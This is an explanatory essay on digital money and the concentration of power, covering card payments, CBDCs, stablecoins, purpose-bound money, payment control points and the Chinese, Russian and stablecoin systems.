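# Programmable Money, AI Monitoring and the Concentration of Power

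## Digital money and the people who keep its records

Digital money exists as entries in a ledger instead of as notes and coins. The ledger shows who holds how much, and whoever keeps it can see, block or alter payments. Most money already takes this form. Agustín Carstens (2023), in *Legitimacy, privacy, integrity, choice*, noted that bank deposits make up the bulk of the money the public uses. Carstens was then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks.

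Central banks and private firms are building systems in which payments can carry rules about who may pay, for what, and until when. AI can read payment records and apply such rules to millions of people at little cost. Critics fear that the combination would let a small group coerce a whole population by deciding what people can buy. Whether this is possible depends first on who handles payments between buyers and sellers.

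### Why a banknote needs no permission

A banknote is a bearer instrument, so whoever holds it can spend it. Handing it over completes the payment, and no third party has to approve or record it. As Kenworthy points out in *Privacy in a cashless society*, the shop's till records that an item has left the stock, but nothing about the buyer unless the buyer volunteers it. Governments do put limits on cash. Carstens remarked that he could buy a bottle of water anonymously but would expect extra scrutiny if he withdrew a large sum or tried to buy a house with banknotes. Those checks happen at the bank or at the house sale, though, and the note itself cannot block a payment.

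A bank balance works differently. It is a debt that the bank owes to its customer, recorded as an entry in the bank's ledger. The customer cannot hand that entry to anyone, so she pays by telling the bank to lower it and to see that somebody else's entry goes up. If the bank does nothing, the money stays where it is. This makes it possible to impose a freeze, an order that stops a person from paying or being paid while the balance remains in place. The bank normally approves a payment within a second or so, which is why few people think of paying by card as asking for permission.

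### One card payment, from shop to settlement

Marek Jessen's *Pay Cashless and Be Clueless About Your Data?* follows a fictional customer, Edith, who buys medicine at a pharmacy. When she taps her card on the terminal, the chip and the terminal together produce a one-time code for that transaction. A payment service provider, the firm that connects the shop to the payment infrastructure, passes the details to the pharmacy's bank, the acquirer. The acquirer sends a request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to Edith's own bank, the issuer. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns to the till by the same route. Banco de España's *What's behind a card payment?* explains that the network writes rules that bind both sides, though it is not a bank to either.

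So far no money has moved. These steps are authorisation, which verifies the cardholder, the card and the available funds. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of scheme and processing fees* calls the next two stages clearing and settlement. In clearing, the two banks exchange the transaction details so that the issuer can post the purchase to Edith's account. Settlement then moves the funds between the banks.

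Carstens (2021), in *Central bank digital currencies*, traced a $100 grocery purchase through a fast payment system, which sends money from one bank account to another almost instantly. The shop gets its $100 at once, but its bank has in effect lent that sum to the shopper's bank until the last step, when the banks settle the net of all their customers' payments on the central bank's ledger. Because this kind of settlement uses totals between banks, the central bank doesn't need to know who bought the groceries.

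The parties further up the chain know much more. The table draws on Jessen and an account by the Swiss Bankers Association, a trade body.

| Party | Part in Edith's payment | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Starts the payment | The goods, the amount and the card details; an online shop can add browsing and purchase history |
| Payment service provider | Links the shop to the system | The payment details, and more if its contract with the shop allows |
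| Acquirer | The pharmacy's bank | The amount, the card number, and the shop's name, branch and location |
| Card network | Carries messages between the banks | The transaction data that pass through it |
| Issuer | Edith's bank | Her identity, the amount, the time and the shop, for every purchase on the card |
| Phone wallet, if she uses one | Stands in for the plastic card | Varies: Google uses payment data to enrich its datasets, while Apple takes a share of the banks' commission instead |

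The Swiss Bankers Association stresses that encryption gives each party only the data it needs, and that the acquirer cannot tell what a customer bought or how she usually spends. That offers some protection, but it does little about the issuer, which can infer most of what a receipt would show from the shop's name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, illustrates this with invented purchases: €2 at a station coffee shop, €20 at a lakeside boat rental and €100 at an abortion clinic. According to the EDPS's *Card-based payments* (2021), card records in some circumstances allow inferences about a person's religion, politics, health or sex life.

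Hardly anyone can see the whole chain. A privacy official admitted to Jessen in an interview, "I don't have an overview of what data is being used." The chain is long, but very few companies handle the middle of it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025) reports that people in the UK made 61% of all payments by card in 2023, and that over 95% of transactions on UK-issued cards go through Visa or Mastercard.

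### CBDCs, stablecoins and tokenised deposits

Three newer kinds of digital money would change who keeps the ledger, or what the ledger can do.

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money in the national unit of account that, like a banknote, is a direct claim on the central bank. A wholesale CBDC is for payments between banks, and Carstens observed that the reserves banks already hold at the central bank are in effect a wholesale CBDC. A retail CBDC is for the public, and the argument over coercion is about this kind. With a retail CBDC, Edith's payment would move a claim on the central bank directly from her to the pharmacy, with no loan between banks.

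Who would see the records of a central bank digital currency depends partly on its design. In a one-tier system the central bank deals with the public itself; in a two-tier system banks or payment firms open the accounts and check identities. Ownership can depend on proving one's identity (an account) or on holding a piece of cryptographic data (a token). Carstens said in 2021 that most proposals used accounts, which he supported because he wanted large payments to be traceable to a person. Tang and Si (2025), in *Central Bank Digital Currencies*, compared 26 systems and found that the most common design had two tiers, tokens and a ledger spread over several computers. The first problem they list with a single central ledger run by one institution is that the operator has too much power and little outside oversight.

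A stablecoin is a digital token whose private issuer aims to keep its value fixed against a currency such as the dollar. The issuer backs the token with assets, typically US government debt or cash, as Carstens noted in a discussion reported by the trade publication Ledger Insights. He dislikes stablecoins and argued that something is wrong with money that needs the word "stable" in front of it.

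A tokenised deposit is a bank deposit recorded as a token on a ledger that can run software. The bank still owes the customer the money, but the software can, for example, let a payment go through only when the goods arrive. These forms of digital money can all be programmable, but don't have to be. Programmable money is money whose units carry rules on how, where or until when anyone can spend them.

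### What banks must already record and report

Anti-money-laundering law made banks record keepers for the state long before anyone proposed a CBDC. A bank must establish a customer's identity before opening an account, then monitor the account for unusual patterns and keep the records. If it suspects money laundering or the financing of terrorism, it must send a suspicious transaction report to the national financial intelligence unit, an agency that works with police at home and abroad. The reported customer may have done nothing wrong. Jessen adds that European tax authorities receive payment data for fraud investigations.

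The legal retention periods for these records range from 3 to 30 years after a customer closes the account, according to the EDPS. It accepts that the fight against tax evasion and organised crime relies on such records, but warns that the same data, if leaked or used for a new purpose, carries a general risk of mass surveillance. Jessen raises the related problem that information a bank gathered for commercial reasons can end up in an investigation, which the customer may never have known was possible.

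A government could therefore find out who pays whom without first creating a new currency, but it would need wider legal access to the records banks already hold and a way to deal with the purchases people still make in cash.

### The fear of total control

The strongest version of the worry starts with the disappearance of cash. A person whom every bank has turned away can still buy bread with cash, but without it every purchase needs the approval of whoever keeps the payment records. If the record keeper is the state, or takes orders from it, the state can block anyone's payments for any reason, down to a single purchase. AI can pick out targets from the payment records and software can block their payments, so the people in charge would no longer need thousands of clerks and police officers, some of whom might refuse. They could stop dissidents from paying for anything instead of imprisoning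 them.

People who have this fear most often quote Carstens himself. On 19 October 2020 he joined an online International Monetary Fund (IMF) panel with the heads of the American, Saudi and Malaysian central banks. The IMF's *Cross-Border Payments* (2020) quotes him as saying that with a CBDC the central bank "will have absolute control on the rules and regulations" that determine its use. He added, "we will have the technology to enforce that."

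Carstens did say it, but critics usually leave out the setting. The panel was about payments between countries, and one of its concerns was that people in poorer countries might abandon their own currency for a foreign digital one. Ledger Insights' *Synopsis*, written the same day, presents his remarks as an answer to that problem. It describes his solution as a modern version of currency controls, in which anyone who wanted to use another country's CBDC would need approval from their own central bank. CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site, reports more of his answer. Carstens said that nobody knows who is using a $100 bill or a 1,000-peso note today, and that a CBDC would allow far more control, which he thought was good news.

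The context narrows Carstens's remark but does not make it harmless, because a system that can stop a foreigner from spending a digital dollar could also stop a citizen. He was describing a capability he liked, not announcing a plan to use it against the public, and he has said that each country must decide for itself whether to issue a CBDC. By 2023 he was arguing that the law must protect users' privacy and that people should keep the choice of cash and bank money. Those arguments are evidence of what he wanted, but they do not bind any central bank.

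The economist Kevin Dowd, in *Totalitarian Money?*, uses the 2020 remark in a general case against CBDCs. He wrongly calls it a speech and adds "absolute control" in square brackets at the end, so that the technology seems to enforce absolute control. In the IMF's version, "that" more naturally means the rules. The change is minor, and Dowd's argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that a CBDC would let central banks watch and control every transaction, and that those in power could use it to silence dissidents, in the worst case by shutting them out of the monetary economy. He considers such a concentration of power wrong in principle, whatever the intentions of those who hold it. He also thinks a CBDC is pointless because private firms already offer everything useful that it could do.

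Some of Dowd's own evidence counts against his argument. He describes the take-up of existing CBDCs as "almost homeopathically low", so blocking people's access to them would harm very few. He answers that officials who want wide adoption will find ways to push people into it. That answer, which he takes from the legal scholar David McGrogan, is a prediction that may or may not prove correct.

A bigger difficulty with Dowd's preference for stablecoins is that the danger he describes does not depend on who issues the money. He complains that anti-money-laundering law stops private firms from giving customers the privacy they want. If a government can get records through private firms, it is hard to see why it could not also stop payments through them.

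### Five conditions for mass coercion

Control of a ledger is not yet control of a population. For money to become a means of mass coercion, all five of these conditions must hold at the same time:

1. Someone other than the holder can block or restrict payments.
2. Those who give the orders can pick out their targets.
3. The orders take effect without the help of people who might refuse.
4. The targets have no exit, meaning no other money with which they can live and trade.
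5. Neither the law nor the design of the payment system stops it.

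## What programmable money is and what it is not

People who fear coercion through payments usually name programmable money as the tool. The term has two nearly opposite meanings. Central bankers mostly mean money that carries its own spending rules, while many engineers mean money that users themselves can write programs for. If a central bank issued money that expired on Friday, a central banker would call it programmable, but an engineer might disagree because only the issuer could write the rule.

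### Money with a rule attached

In January 2023, Fabio Panetta, then a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, promised that the digital euro, the ECB's planned retail CBDC, would never be programmable money. He was using the term in the central bankers' sense. He said the ECB would not limit where, when or to whom people could pay, because that would turn the digital euro into a voucher, and "central banks issue money, not vouchers." Two central bank economists, Lee and Martin (2026), quote the speech in *Programming Money Without Programmable Money*.

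The comparison with a voucher is a good one because a €10 lunch voucher is worth €10 only to somebody who wants lunch from a shop that takes it. Anyone offered the voucher has to check what it can buy before accepting it, which nobody does with a €10 note. Lee and Martin call this freedom from checking the "no questions asked" quality of good money. It depends partly on fungibility, meaning that any unit can replace any other.

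The Council of the EU's *Presidency consolidated draft Articles of the Digital Euro Regulation* (2025) defines programmable money as "units of digital money with an intrinsic logic that limits each unit's full fungibility". The word "intrinsic" points to a rule in the unit itself rather than in a bank's computer.

The same draft has a separate term, "conditional digital euro payment transaction", for a payment that goes out automatically once it meets conditions agreed by the payer and payee. This is more commonly called a programmable payment, and a standing order for rent is a familiar example. Software starts the payment, but the money is ordinary money before and after. The blogger J. P. Koning pointed out on Moneyness (2020) that software already pays Microsoft's suppliers, and concluded that programmable money has existed for ages. That is true if the term covers automated payments.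 But Microsoft chooses when its own software pays, whereas programmable money in Panetta's sense carries a rule set by somebody else, which passes to the next holder along with the money.

### Money that users can program

George, Dryja and Narula (2023), in *A Framework for Programmability in Digital Currency*, set out the engineers' meaning. The three worked at the MIT Media Lab, and they complain that people keep confusing programmable money with restricted money, meaning any money whose use someone other than the holder limits. Their own definition has four parts:

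1. Stored value: a well-defined format for recording money and data.
2. Instructions: a set of commands with which people can write programs that read those records and set conditions for moving the money.
3. A coherence guarantee: something that convinces the participants that a program will run as written.
4. Permissions: rules on who may write programs, run them and check that they ran correctly.

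A US bank account is not programmable money. The bank keeps the records in an internal database whose format few outsiders know, and it offers at most a few commands. It also decides who may use those commands, and it could reverse or alter what a program did without outsiders being able to check.

The coherence guarantee, an idea from Alexander Lee's Federal Reserve note *What is programmable money?* (2021), is a guarantee that money and its programming will stay together and keep working. Lee observed that digital money and software for automating it had both existed for decades, but people began to speak of programmable money only after cryptocurrencies joined the two. Every bitcoin comes with a script that states the conditions for spending it, whereas a bank's ledger works without any programming. Lee's example of a weak guarantee is Fidor Bank UK, which let other software send instructions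 to its accounts. When the bank closed after less than four years, its customers still had a right to their money but lost the programming.

Lee argued that technology alone cannot supply the guarantee, and that somebody must also have an economic, legal or reputational reason to keep the system running honestly. In Bitcoin, a cheat would have to pay for a great deal of electricity. On a ledger with a single operator, the operator can rewrite any record whatever the technology, so users have to rely on the law and the operator's concern for its reputation. George and colleagues add that the operator will come under pressure to break its own guarantee, for example when a thief exploits a mistake in a program and the victims want the payment reversed.

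A strong guarantee that programs will always run as written would hinder coercion, because nobody, including the government, could change the rules overnight. A ruler who wanted to do so would be better served by a ledger without that guarantee.

#### What the programs can do

George and colleagues sort programs into three levels. At Level 1, the system checks only a digital signature. Whoever has the secret key can move the money, though the system can require several people to sign. A program can also add a time condition, such as keeping a payment pending until an agreed date. They call this Level 1.5. At Level 2, which includes Bitcoin, each amount of money carries a small script that sets the conditions for spending it. The script generally can't read data outside itself, so it could not pay someone half of another account's balance.

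Level 3 programs can read and change records that the whole system shares. Ethereum, the blockchain on which many stablecoins run, works this way. In one of the MIT examples, a program reads several users' balances and sends money only if their average reaches a threshold.

The level determines which restrictions are possible. A Bitcoin script controls how a coin's current owner can spend it, but it doesn't normally limit what the next owner does. Developers have discussed an extension, called covenants, that would let one script restrict later scripts. A rule that depends on a person's past purchases needs a record of them, which takes something like Level 3.

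#### Where the programs sit

A program can sit in any of four places in a payment system, and the place largely settles who controls it.

- Users can submit programs that run inside the core system. These are smart contracts, and Levels 1 to 3 describe them.
- The operator can write rules into the core system's own code. Users have no say in these.
- A user can run a program on her own device. In the MIT example, Alice's computer logs into her bank every month and pays Bob.
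- A bank or payment firm can run programs for its customers. *Application of Programmability to Commercial Banking and Payments* (2024), by researchers from MIT and J.P. Morgan, describes clients placing their own instructions inside the bank's systems.

George and colleagues put expiry dates and lists of approved recipients in the operator's code. They warn that this might give the operator too much fine-grained control over the currency. Yet a system with only operator-written rules does not meet their definition of programmable money, because users cannot add their own programs. So a central bank could issue money that expires and truthfully say that, by this MIT definition, it is not programmable. To interpret such a denial, readers need to know which definition the bank is using.

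Programming money is different from restricting its use. A bank can restrict what customers do with ordinary deposits, and an open system can let people write complex programs without restricting anyone.

### Purpose-bound money, step by step

Singapore's central bank has proposed something in between. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Purpose Bound Money (PBM) Technical Whitepaper* (2023) explains that if rules were put into money itself, every new rule would mean reprogramming all the money in circulation or issuing several kinds of money that don't exchange freely for one another. Purpose-bound money instead wraps ordinary digital money, unchanged, in a smart contract that releases it only when a payment meets certain conditions. The shop that receives the money can then spend it on anything.

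The Singaporean bank DBS (2022) announced a four-week pilot of programmable government vouchers with up to 1,000 consumers and six merchants.

*ERC-7291* (Orchid-Dev, Liew and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a draft technical standard for Ethereum. A city could use it, for example, to give residents $10 meal vouchers that are valid until 31 December.

1. Creation. The city registers a type of voucher with a name, a face value of $10 and an expiry date. Under the standard, nobody can change these details afterwards.
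2. Loading. The city pays $10 in stablecoins into the contract for each voucher. The contract checks that the resident's address, which works like an account number, is not on a blocklist, and then issues the voucher.
3. The check. When the resident pays at a café, the contract looks for the café's address on the list of approved merchants, makes sure it is not also on the blocklist, and compares the date with the expiry date.
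4. Unwrapping. If everything is in order, the contract destroys the voucher and sends the café $10 in stablecoins.
5. Expiry. From January the resident can do nothing with an unused voucher, and the city can take back the stablecoins behind it.

The rule at the centre of this takes only a few lines:

```
pay(voucher, recipient):
    if recipient is on the blocklist:        stop
    if today is after voucher.expiry:        stop
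    if recipient is an approved merchant:
        destroy the voucher
        send voucher.value in stablecoins to recipient
    else if voucher.transferable:
        pass the voucher on, with its rule still attached
    else:                                    stop
```

The expiry date is fixed, but according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the voucher's creator can add addresses to the lists or remove them at any time during the voucher's life. The city in the example could therefore remove every café from the list this afternoon, which would affect residents in almost the same way as making the vouchers expire early. The standard provides for a public record of each change to the lists, so residents could at least see what had happened.

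Issuers can add further conditions. Orchid-Dev and colleagues describe a series of vouchers, only half of which a user may spend in supermarkets, and an extra program that keeps count. They also mention daily spending limits and programs that track how people use their vouchers. Such a contract has access to the addresses, amount and time of a payment, but not to a list of the goods bought. To enforce a rule against buying alcohol, it would need the shop or some other outside source to supply that information.

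The wrapper and the money can also come from different bodies. The Singaporean whitepaper envisages a government agency wrapping tokenised deposits from a commercial bank. A country could therefore reject a CBDC and still have state-written rules on digital money.

### Five hard cases

The definitions are easier to judge on familiar examples.

| Case | Who sets the rule | What the rule applies to | What it is |
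|---|---|---|---|
| Gift card | The shop or card issuer | The card's balance, whoever holds it | Restricted money, and a close relative of purpose-bound money |
| Standing order | The payer, who can cancel it | One series of payments | Programmable payment |
| Food-benefit card | The state | The balance it gives the recipient | Restricted money, with or without programming |
| Frozen bank account | A court or public authority, through the bank | A person or an account | Freeze |
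| Stablecoin with a blocklist | The issuer | Listed addresses | Freeze carried out by the token's software |

Lee and Martin think the usual line between programmable money and programmable payments is "blurry at best". They propose asking whether the holder can pass the restricted thing on, and whether using it as intended gives the recipient ordinary money. If the holder can pass it on but it never turns into ordinary money, it is pure programmable money. Their example is a token that can only ever buy coffee, even for the barista who accepts it. If the holder can't pass it on but the recipient gets ordinary money, it is a pure programmable payment, such as a direct debit.

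A gift card is a hybrid on this test. When its owner uses it at the coffee shop, the shop is paid in ordinary money. The owner could also trade it for a hot dog, but the hot dog seller would then hold a coffee card and would probably want a discount for accepting it.

If only the named recipient can use the food-benefit card, and the supermarket receives ordinary money, the test puts the card in the same category as a direct debit. That makes sense for Lee and Martin, who want to work out whether restricted units would circulate and at what price. It is much less useful for judging coercion, where who wrote the rule matters more than how the money circulates. A customer can cancel her direct debit, but not the state's rule about what her benefits may buy.

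Their analysis does point to a real obstacle to issuing restricted money. A central bank could keep restricted units at full value by promising to exchange them one for one for ordinary money, but then any holder could remove the restriction by exchanging them. To keep the restriction, the bank would have to refuse such exchanges, and people would then have reason to value the restricted units at less than ordinary money.

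The stablecoin is the hardest of the five to place. The check is in the token's own code, which sounds like the Council's "intrinsic logic", and a token stuck at a blocked address is not as good as one that can move. But every token has the same code, and the list names addresses rather than particular tokens. A token that moves between unlisted addresses carries no special restriction. Blocking an address is therefore closer to freezing a bank account than to issuing a voucher.

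### Why a freeze needs no programmable money

A bank can freeze an ordinary deposit, whose units carry no rules, just by ignoring the owner's instructions.

The Council's draft on the digital euro defines programmable money separately from an asset freeze under EU sanctions. The Council's later negotiating mandate and the European Parliament's text (2026) both allow users' names and account identifiers to be processed so that such freezes can take effect. A digital euro without programmable money could therefore still be closed to a person on a sanctions list. How far it would be closed is not yet settled. Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026) reported on 19 November that EU negotiators had failed to reach a deal and that access for sanctioned people was among the open points. Panetta's promise doesn't settle this either, since he was talking about limits that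 the ECB itself might set.

A freeze is also harsher than most programmed rules. A rule that limits money to food still lets its holder eat, but someone whose only account is frozen has to find other money or get help from other people.

Programming makes restrictions on money more precise. A freeze usually covers a whole account, but a program can apply one rule to this $10 and another to the next. It can also treat two people in the same shop differently, or allow a purchase only on certain days. A bank could apply many of the same restrictions to ordinary accounts, but a government that wanted them nationwide would need every bank to build them into its systems. With a shared contract like the one in ERC-7291, one edit to a list changes the rules for every voucher holder's next payment.

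Suppose an official wants to keep a government critic away from a march in the capital. If her money runs on programs that he controls, he can stop her from buying train tickets that day while still letting her buy groceries. If he could only freeze her account, he would have to block the groceries too.

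## Who can impose a rule on a payment

An official who wants to block a critic's payment for a train ticket has to act somewhere along its path. A control point is a place on that path where someone can see a payment, block it or attach a rule to it. Most cashless payments pass through several. The more organisations run these points, the more people the official has to persuade or order, and some of them might refuse.

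### Six control points

The identity check happens when a bank or wallet provider decides whether to open an account for the critic, before she has paid for anything. Each provider can refuse her on its own, but that denies her only one account. The law sets the minimum rules for the check, so a legal change applies to every provider at once. The check also connects an account number to a person, which makes the later control points more useful to the official.

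Her wallet software, usually a phone app, turns her tap into a payment instruction. The app's maker can see the instruction and can release an update that blocks it. The update stops her only if she can't switch to another app. A bank's customer usually has to use the bank's app, but someone who holds a stablecoin herself can enter her secret key into any compatible wallet.

The bank or wallet provider then receives the instruction. It knows her name and sees every payment she makes through it. It can block a single payment or the whole account without asking anyone, and it can tighten its own rules as far as the law and its contract with her allow.

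The payment takes effect on the issuer's ledger. With an ordinary deposit, the bank is both provider and issuer, but in other systems a separate organisation keeps the ledger. That organisation can change the rules for all users at once, though it may see only addresses and amounts.

The shop is the only party to a payment that always sees the goods. It can refuse a customer at its terminal, and its bank can cut off the shop. An official who wants to keep everyone off a train needs only the railway's cooperation. If he wants to stop one particular person from paying at the terminal, every ticket seller has to take part, and the ticket machines must be able to identify who is paying.

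Conversion into cash is the last control point. The bank sees the amount and place of a withdrawal and can cap or refuse it. After that, as Goodell and Al Nakib point out in *The Development of Central Bank Digital Currency in China* (2021), the customer can typically spend the money with little risk of being profiled. An official who stops people from withdrawing cash therefore makes the other five control points more powerful.

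### How many organisations have to agree

A payment goes through only if every control point on its route allows it, so one refusal can stop it. Stopping a person from paying at all is harder, because she may have other routes and every one must be blocked. In network theory, the smallest set of points that can block every route is called a minimum cut.

Suppose Edith, the pharmacy customer, has accounts at three banks. All three would have to block her payments to stop her paying from a bank account, and a fourth bank might still accept her as a customer. Visa and Mastercard could together stop nearly all her card payments, but they would probably need the banks to tell them which card numbers are hers.

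A court or ministry can bind all the banks with a single order, but each bank's staff and lawyers still have to carry it out, and they can object, delay or make mistakes. Few of them would object to an order against one suspected fraudster, but many would have a reason to object to an order against a tenth of the population, for example because it would include their relatives.

### China's e-CNY

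The People's Bank of China (PBOC) issues the e-CNY, or digital yuan, which it began researching in 2014 and piloting in late 2019. The currency has a two-tier design in which the PBOC runs the central system, while banks and other authorised operators open the wallets.

In 2021 the PBOC described its approach to privacy as "managed anonymity" (also translated as "controllable anonymity"). It wanted small payments to be untraceable and said people could transfer e-CNY without a bank account, even offline. It also wanted to keep the identity checks that international anti-money-laundering rules require.

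Goodell and Al Nakib agreed with the PBOC that the e-CNY should be like cash, but concluded that it wasn't. Since an authorised operator provides, opens and manages each wallet, they saw the wallet as an account under another name, or at best something like a prepaid debit card held under a pseudonym. Their test is whether the user needs permission from a gatekeeper who possesses the money, as she does with a bank deposit but not with cash. They proposed wallets that users control themselves. Managed anonymity depends on a rule about who may look at the records, and the people who run the system can change that rule.

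On 1 January 2026 the e-CNY changed from what the PBOC calls digital cash to what its deputy governor Lu Lei calls "digital deposit money" in China Daily's *Advancing from digital cash to digital deposit money* (2026). The e-CNY in a commercial bank's wallet is now a debt of that bank, and balances in real-name wallets earn interest. According to China Daily's *China upgrades e-CNY infrastructure for digital deposit era* (2026), Lu said the change answered banks' worry that digital cash would draw deposits away from them. The interest also gives people a reason to use real-name wallets and give up whatever anonymity they had.

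Strictly speaking, such a balance is no longer a CBDC, because the holder's claim is now on a commercial bank rather than the PBOC. But the PBOC is still in the payment path. Lu described the upgraded infrastructure as a central bank platform that combines issuance, retail and wholesale payments, cross-border transactions and smart contracts.

The PBOC's operating centre presented a new service framework for the smart contracts on 21 October. Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026) describes it as a way for financial institutions to share and reuse services and combine them to suit their customers. China has tested e-CNY that expires, but the framework's stated purpose is to lower costs and spread the currency's use.

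By the end of September 2026, people and institutions had made 4.3 billion e-CNY transactions worth about 31 trillion yuan ($4.61 trillion). These totals are a poor measure of how much ordinary people depend on the currency. There were 99.67 million transactions in September, roughly one for every 14 people in China. They came to about 1.87 trillion yuan, or nearly 19,000 yuan ($2,800) each, far more than a trip to the supermarket costs. The number of transactions had grown by 12% in a year and their value by 123%, so the average payment had doubled. Much of the growth presumably comes from businesses and public bodies, and a person whose e-CNY wallet was blocked today could still do most of her shopping.

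### Russia's digital ruble

The digital ruble has been in general use since 1 September 2026, and its design is more centralised than China's. The accounts are on a platform owned by the Bank of Russia, the central bank. Its deputy governor, Zulfiya Kakhrumanova, told the upper house of parliament in November that the Bank of Russia, not a commercial bank, is responsible for the money in a digital wallet. *ЦБ* (2026), by the Russian news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ), reports that she added that the platform has uniform rules and fees and is the only one that brings together citizens, businesses, banks and the state.

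People reach their wallets through ordinary banking apps. Meduza's *Russia's 'digital ruble' goes live on September 1. Here's what we know* explains that the same wallet can work through two banks at once, for example Sber and T-Bank. A user turned away by one bank can therefore use the other, but both apps lead to one account at the central bank, and neither would help if the Bank of Russia suspended that account. The platform standard, Банк России's *Требования операционно-технологического взаимодействия на платформе цифрового рубля* (2024), has a section on suspending, restoring and ending a user's access. ПРАЙМ's *Более 140 банков подключены к платформе цифрового рубля, заявили в ЦБ* (2026) reports that by 10 November, 38 banks had connected to the platform and more than 140 others were in the process. Each additional bank gives users another way to reach the same central bank ledger.

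The Bank of Russia can also change the platform's rules by its own directive. Payments law requires it to notify participants, as it did in *Уведомление о планируемых изменениях c 06.04.2026 в правила платформы цифрового рубля*. One change in that notice clarified how anti-money-laundering law applies to participants. The directive behind it dated from October 2025, so the banks were learning of a decision the central bank had already made.

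The central bank and Rosfinmonitoring, Russia's financial intelligence agency, have access to information about transactions. Meduza notes that the central bank could already trace most cashless payments easily. But commercial banks used to monitor the payments, and on the new platform the state does so directly.

Russia's finance ministry has begun paying some employees in digital rubles. *В Минфине начали выплачивать зарплату в цифровых рублях* (Капустина, 2026) reports that the ministry dates the first payment to 1 October, but the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, had said on 21 September that staff with digital wallets were already receiving their pay this way. The ministry says that any Russian can ask to be paid in digital rubles and that nobody has to do so.

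Ведомости's *Силуанов назвал преимущества цифрового рубля для граждан и бюджета* (2026) reports that Siluanov publicly named two main advantages of the digital ruble: free transactions for citizens and, for the government, the ability to control whether budget money goes where it should. The Russian verb, *kontrolirovat'*, can mean to check as well as to control. ПРАЙМ's *Минфин в 2026 году осуществил перечисления в цифровых рублях* (2026) reports that the ministry also used digital rubles in 2026 for subsidies and for transfers to some publicly funded organisations. Checking that a subsidy reached the right contractor is ordinary auditing, and in a country with a lot of embezzlement it could do some good.

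So far hardly anyone uses the currency. Ильина (2026), in *Интерес, но*, reports that Russians had opened more than 300,000 wallets by 10 November and attributes the interest mainly to curiosity. ПРАЙМ's *Россияне совершили более 15 тысяч операций цифровыми рублями* (2026) cites central bank figures of just over 15,000 payments in the third quarter, worth 10 million rubles, or about 670 rubles each. Most wallet holders can't have paid for anything with the currency that quarter.

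### Dollar stablecoins

Anyone can hold Tether's USDT or Circle's USDC, the two largest dollar stablecoins, at an address on a public blockchain without opening an account at either company. In that respect the coins resemble cash, but each issuer keeps a blocklist.

Tether's published contract on Ethereum has one function that adds an address to a blacklist, which freezes the tokens there so that their owner can't send them. Another function, the burn, destroys all the tokens at a blacklisted address. Tether can then issue the same number of new tokens to somebody else, such as the victim of a theft. Tether can lift a freeze later, but a burn leaves no balance to release.

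Blockchain records are public, so outsiders can see when Tether freezes an address. EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026) found from these records that Tether had frozen all five addresses in a single Ethereum block, a batch of transactions that the network adds about every twelve seconds. Some freezes carry out a government's decisions. In July 2026, Tether froze the USDT in 131 wallets on the Tron blockchain after an update to US sanctions, according to the headline of NewsBTC's *Tether Freezes USDT in 131 TRON Wallets Under Updated OFAC Sanctions* (2026).

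A much larger case followed on 29 October, when hackers appeared to have taken billions of dollars from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reconstructs how quickly the issuers Tether and Circle reacted. Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million, according to AsiaOne's *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security incident* (2026), and Binance put the total across all issuers at $2.54 billion. Binance also stopped withdrawals for a time, so customers could not take out the coins they kept at the exchange, even though no issuer had blocked them.

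Few people would object to freezing stolen money, but *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers. An hour is also too short for a court to hear the people affected before a freeze.

The US GENIUS Act of 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to have the technical means to seize, freeze or burn coins, or to prevent their transfer, and to do so when lawfully ordered. An order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, identify the coins or accounts with reasonable precision, and be open to review or appeal. Foreign issuers whose coins trade on American platforms need the same capability. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, and *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the detailed rules on sanctions are still to come.

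A stablecoin issuer can freeze the coins a person already holds by adding her address to its blocklist, but she can create a new address in seconds. To keep her from using the coin at all, the issuer would have to find and block each new one. Exchanges make this easier because they know their customers' names.

### What exists and what critics predict

The power to see and block payments is documented in all four systems, but much of what people fear from the two state currencies is still only planned or predicted.

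Meduza warns that a state digital currency could "in theory" carry a code that limits its use, so that child benefits, for example, would work only for certain purchases. Russia has not introduced this. Smart contracts for the digital ruble are still only planned, and Meduza's example of one is a flat purchase in which the seller receives the money as soon as the buyer becomes the owner. Limits on benefits are plausible, because benefits are budget money and Siluanov wants to know where budget money goes. But controlling which groceries a family can buy would be a very different use of the platform from tracking a grant to a ministry.

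Some of the promised protections don't exist yet either. The Bank of Russia says people will be able to spend digital rubles offline, but even the pilot won't start until November 2027, according to Ведомости's *ЦБ запустит пилотный режим офлайн-платежей цифровыми рублями в ноябре 2027 года* (2026). A parliamentary committee chairman cited in Мамров's *В Минфине РФ начали выплачивать зарплату в цифровых рублях* (2026) says cash machines for digital rubles may appear in 2027. Until then, holders must move the money to an ordinary bank account before withdrawing it as cash.

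*The Programmable State* (Fanusie and Jin, 2025) argues that the two tiers and programmability of China's e-CNY make closer tracking possible. It predicts more surveillance of citizens and economic retaliation against foreign firms. Fanusie and Jin have good grounds for saying that the system could be used this way, but that does not show that it has been. Fanusie also works for the Crypto Council for Innovation, whose industry competes with state currencies, and the paper recommends that Washington encourage private digital finance in the United States.

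### The four systems compared

The table considers each form of money separately and does not account for whether a person could switch to another. The entry on how many organisations could shut someone out of the e-CNY is an inference from the PBOC's central platform.

| | Bank account | e-CNY in a bank wallet | Digital ruble | Dollar stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the money | The customer's bank | The wallet bank, since January 2026 | The Bank of Russia | The issuing company |
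| Who can see a payment | The bank, with the payer's name; the authorities through reports and requests | The wallet operator and the PBOC's platform, with anonymity promised for small payments | The Bank of Russia and Rosfinmonitoring | Anyone, by address; exchanges know their customers' names |
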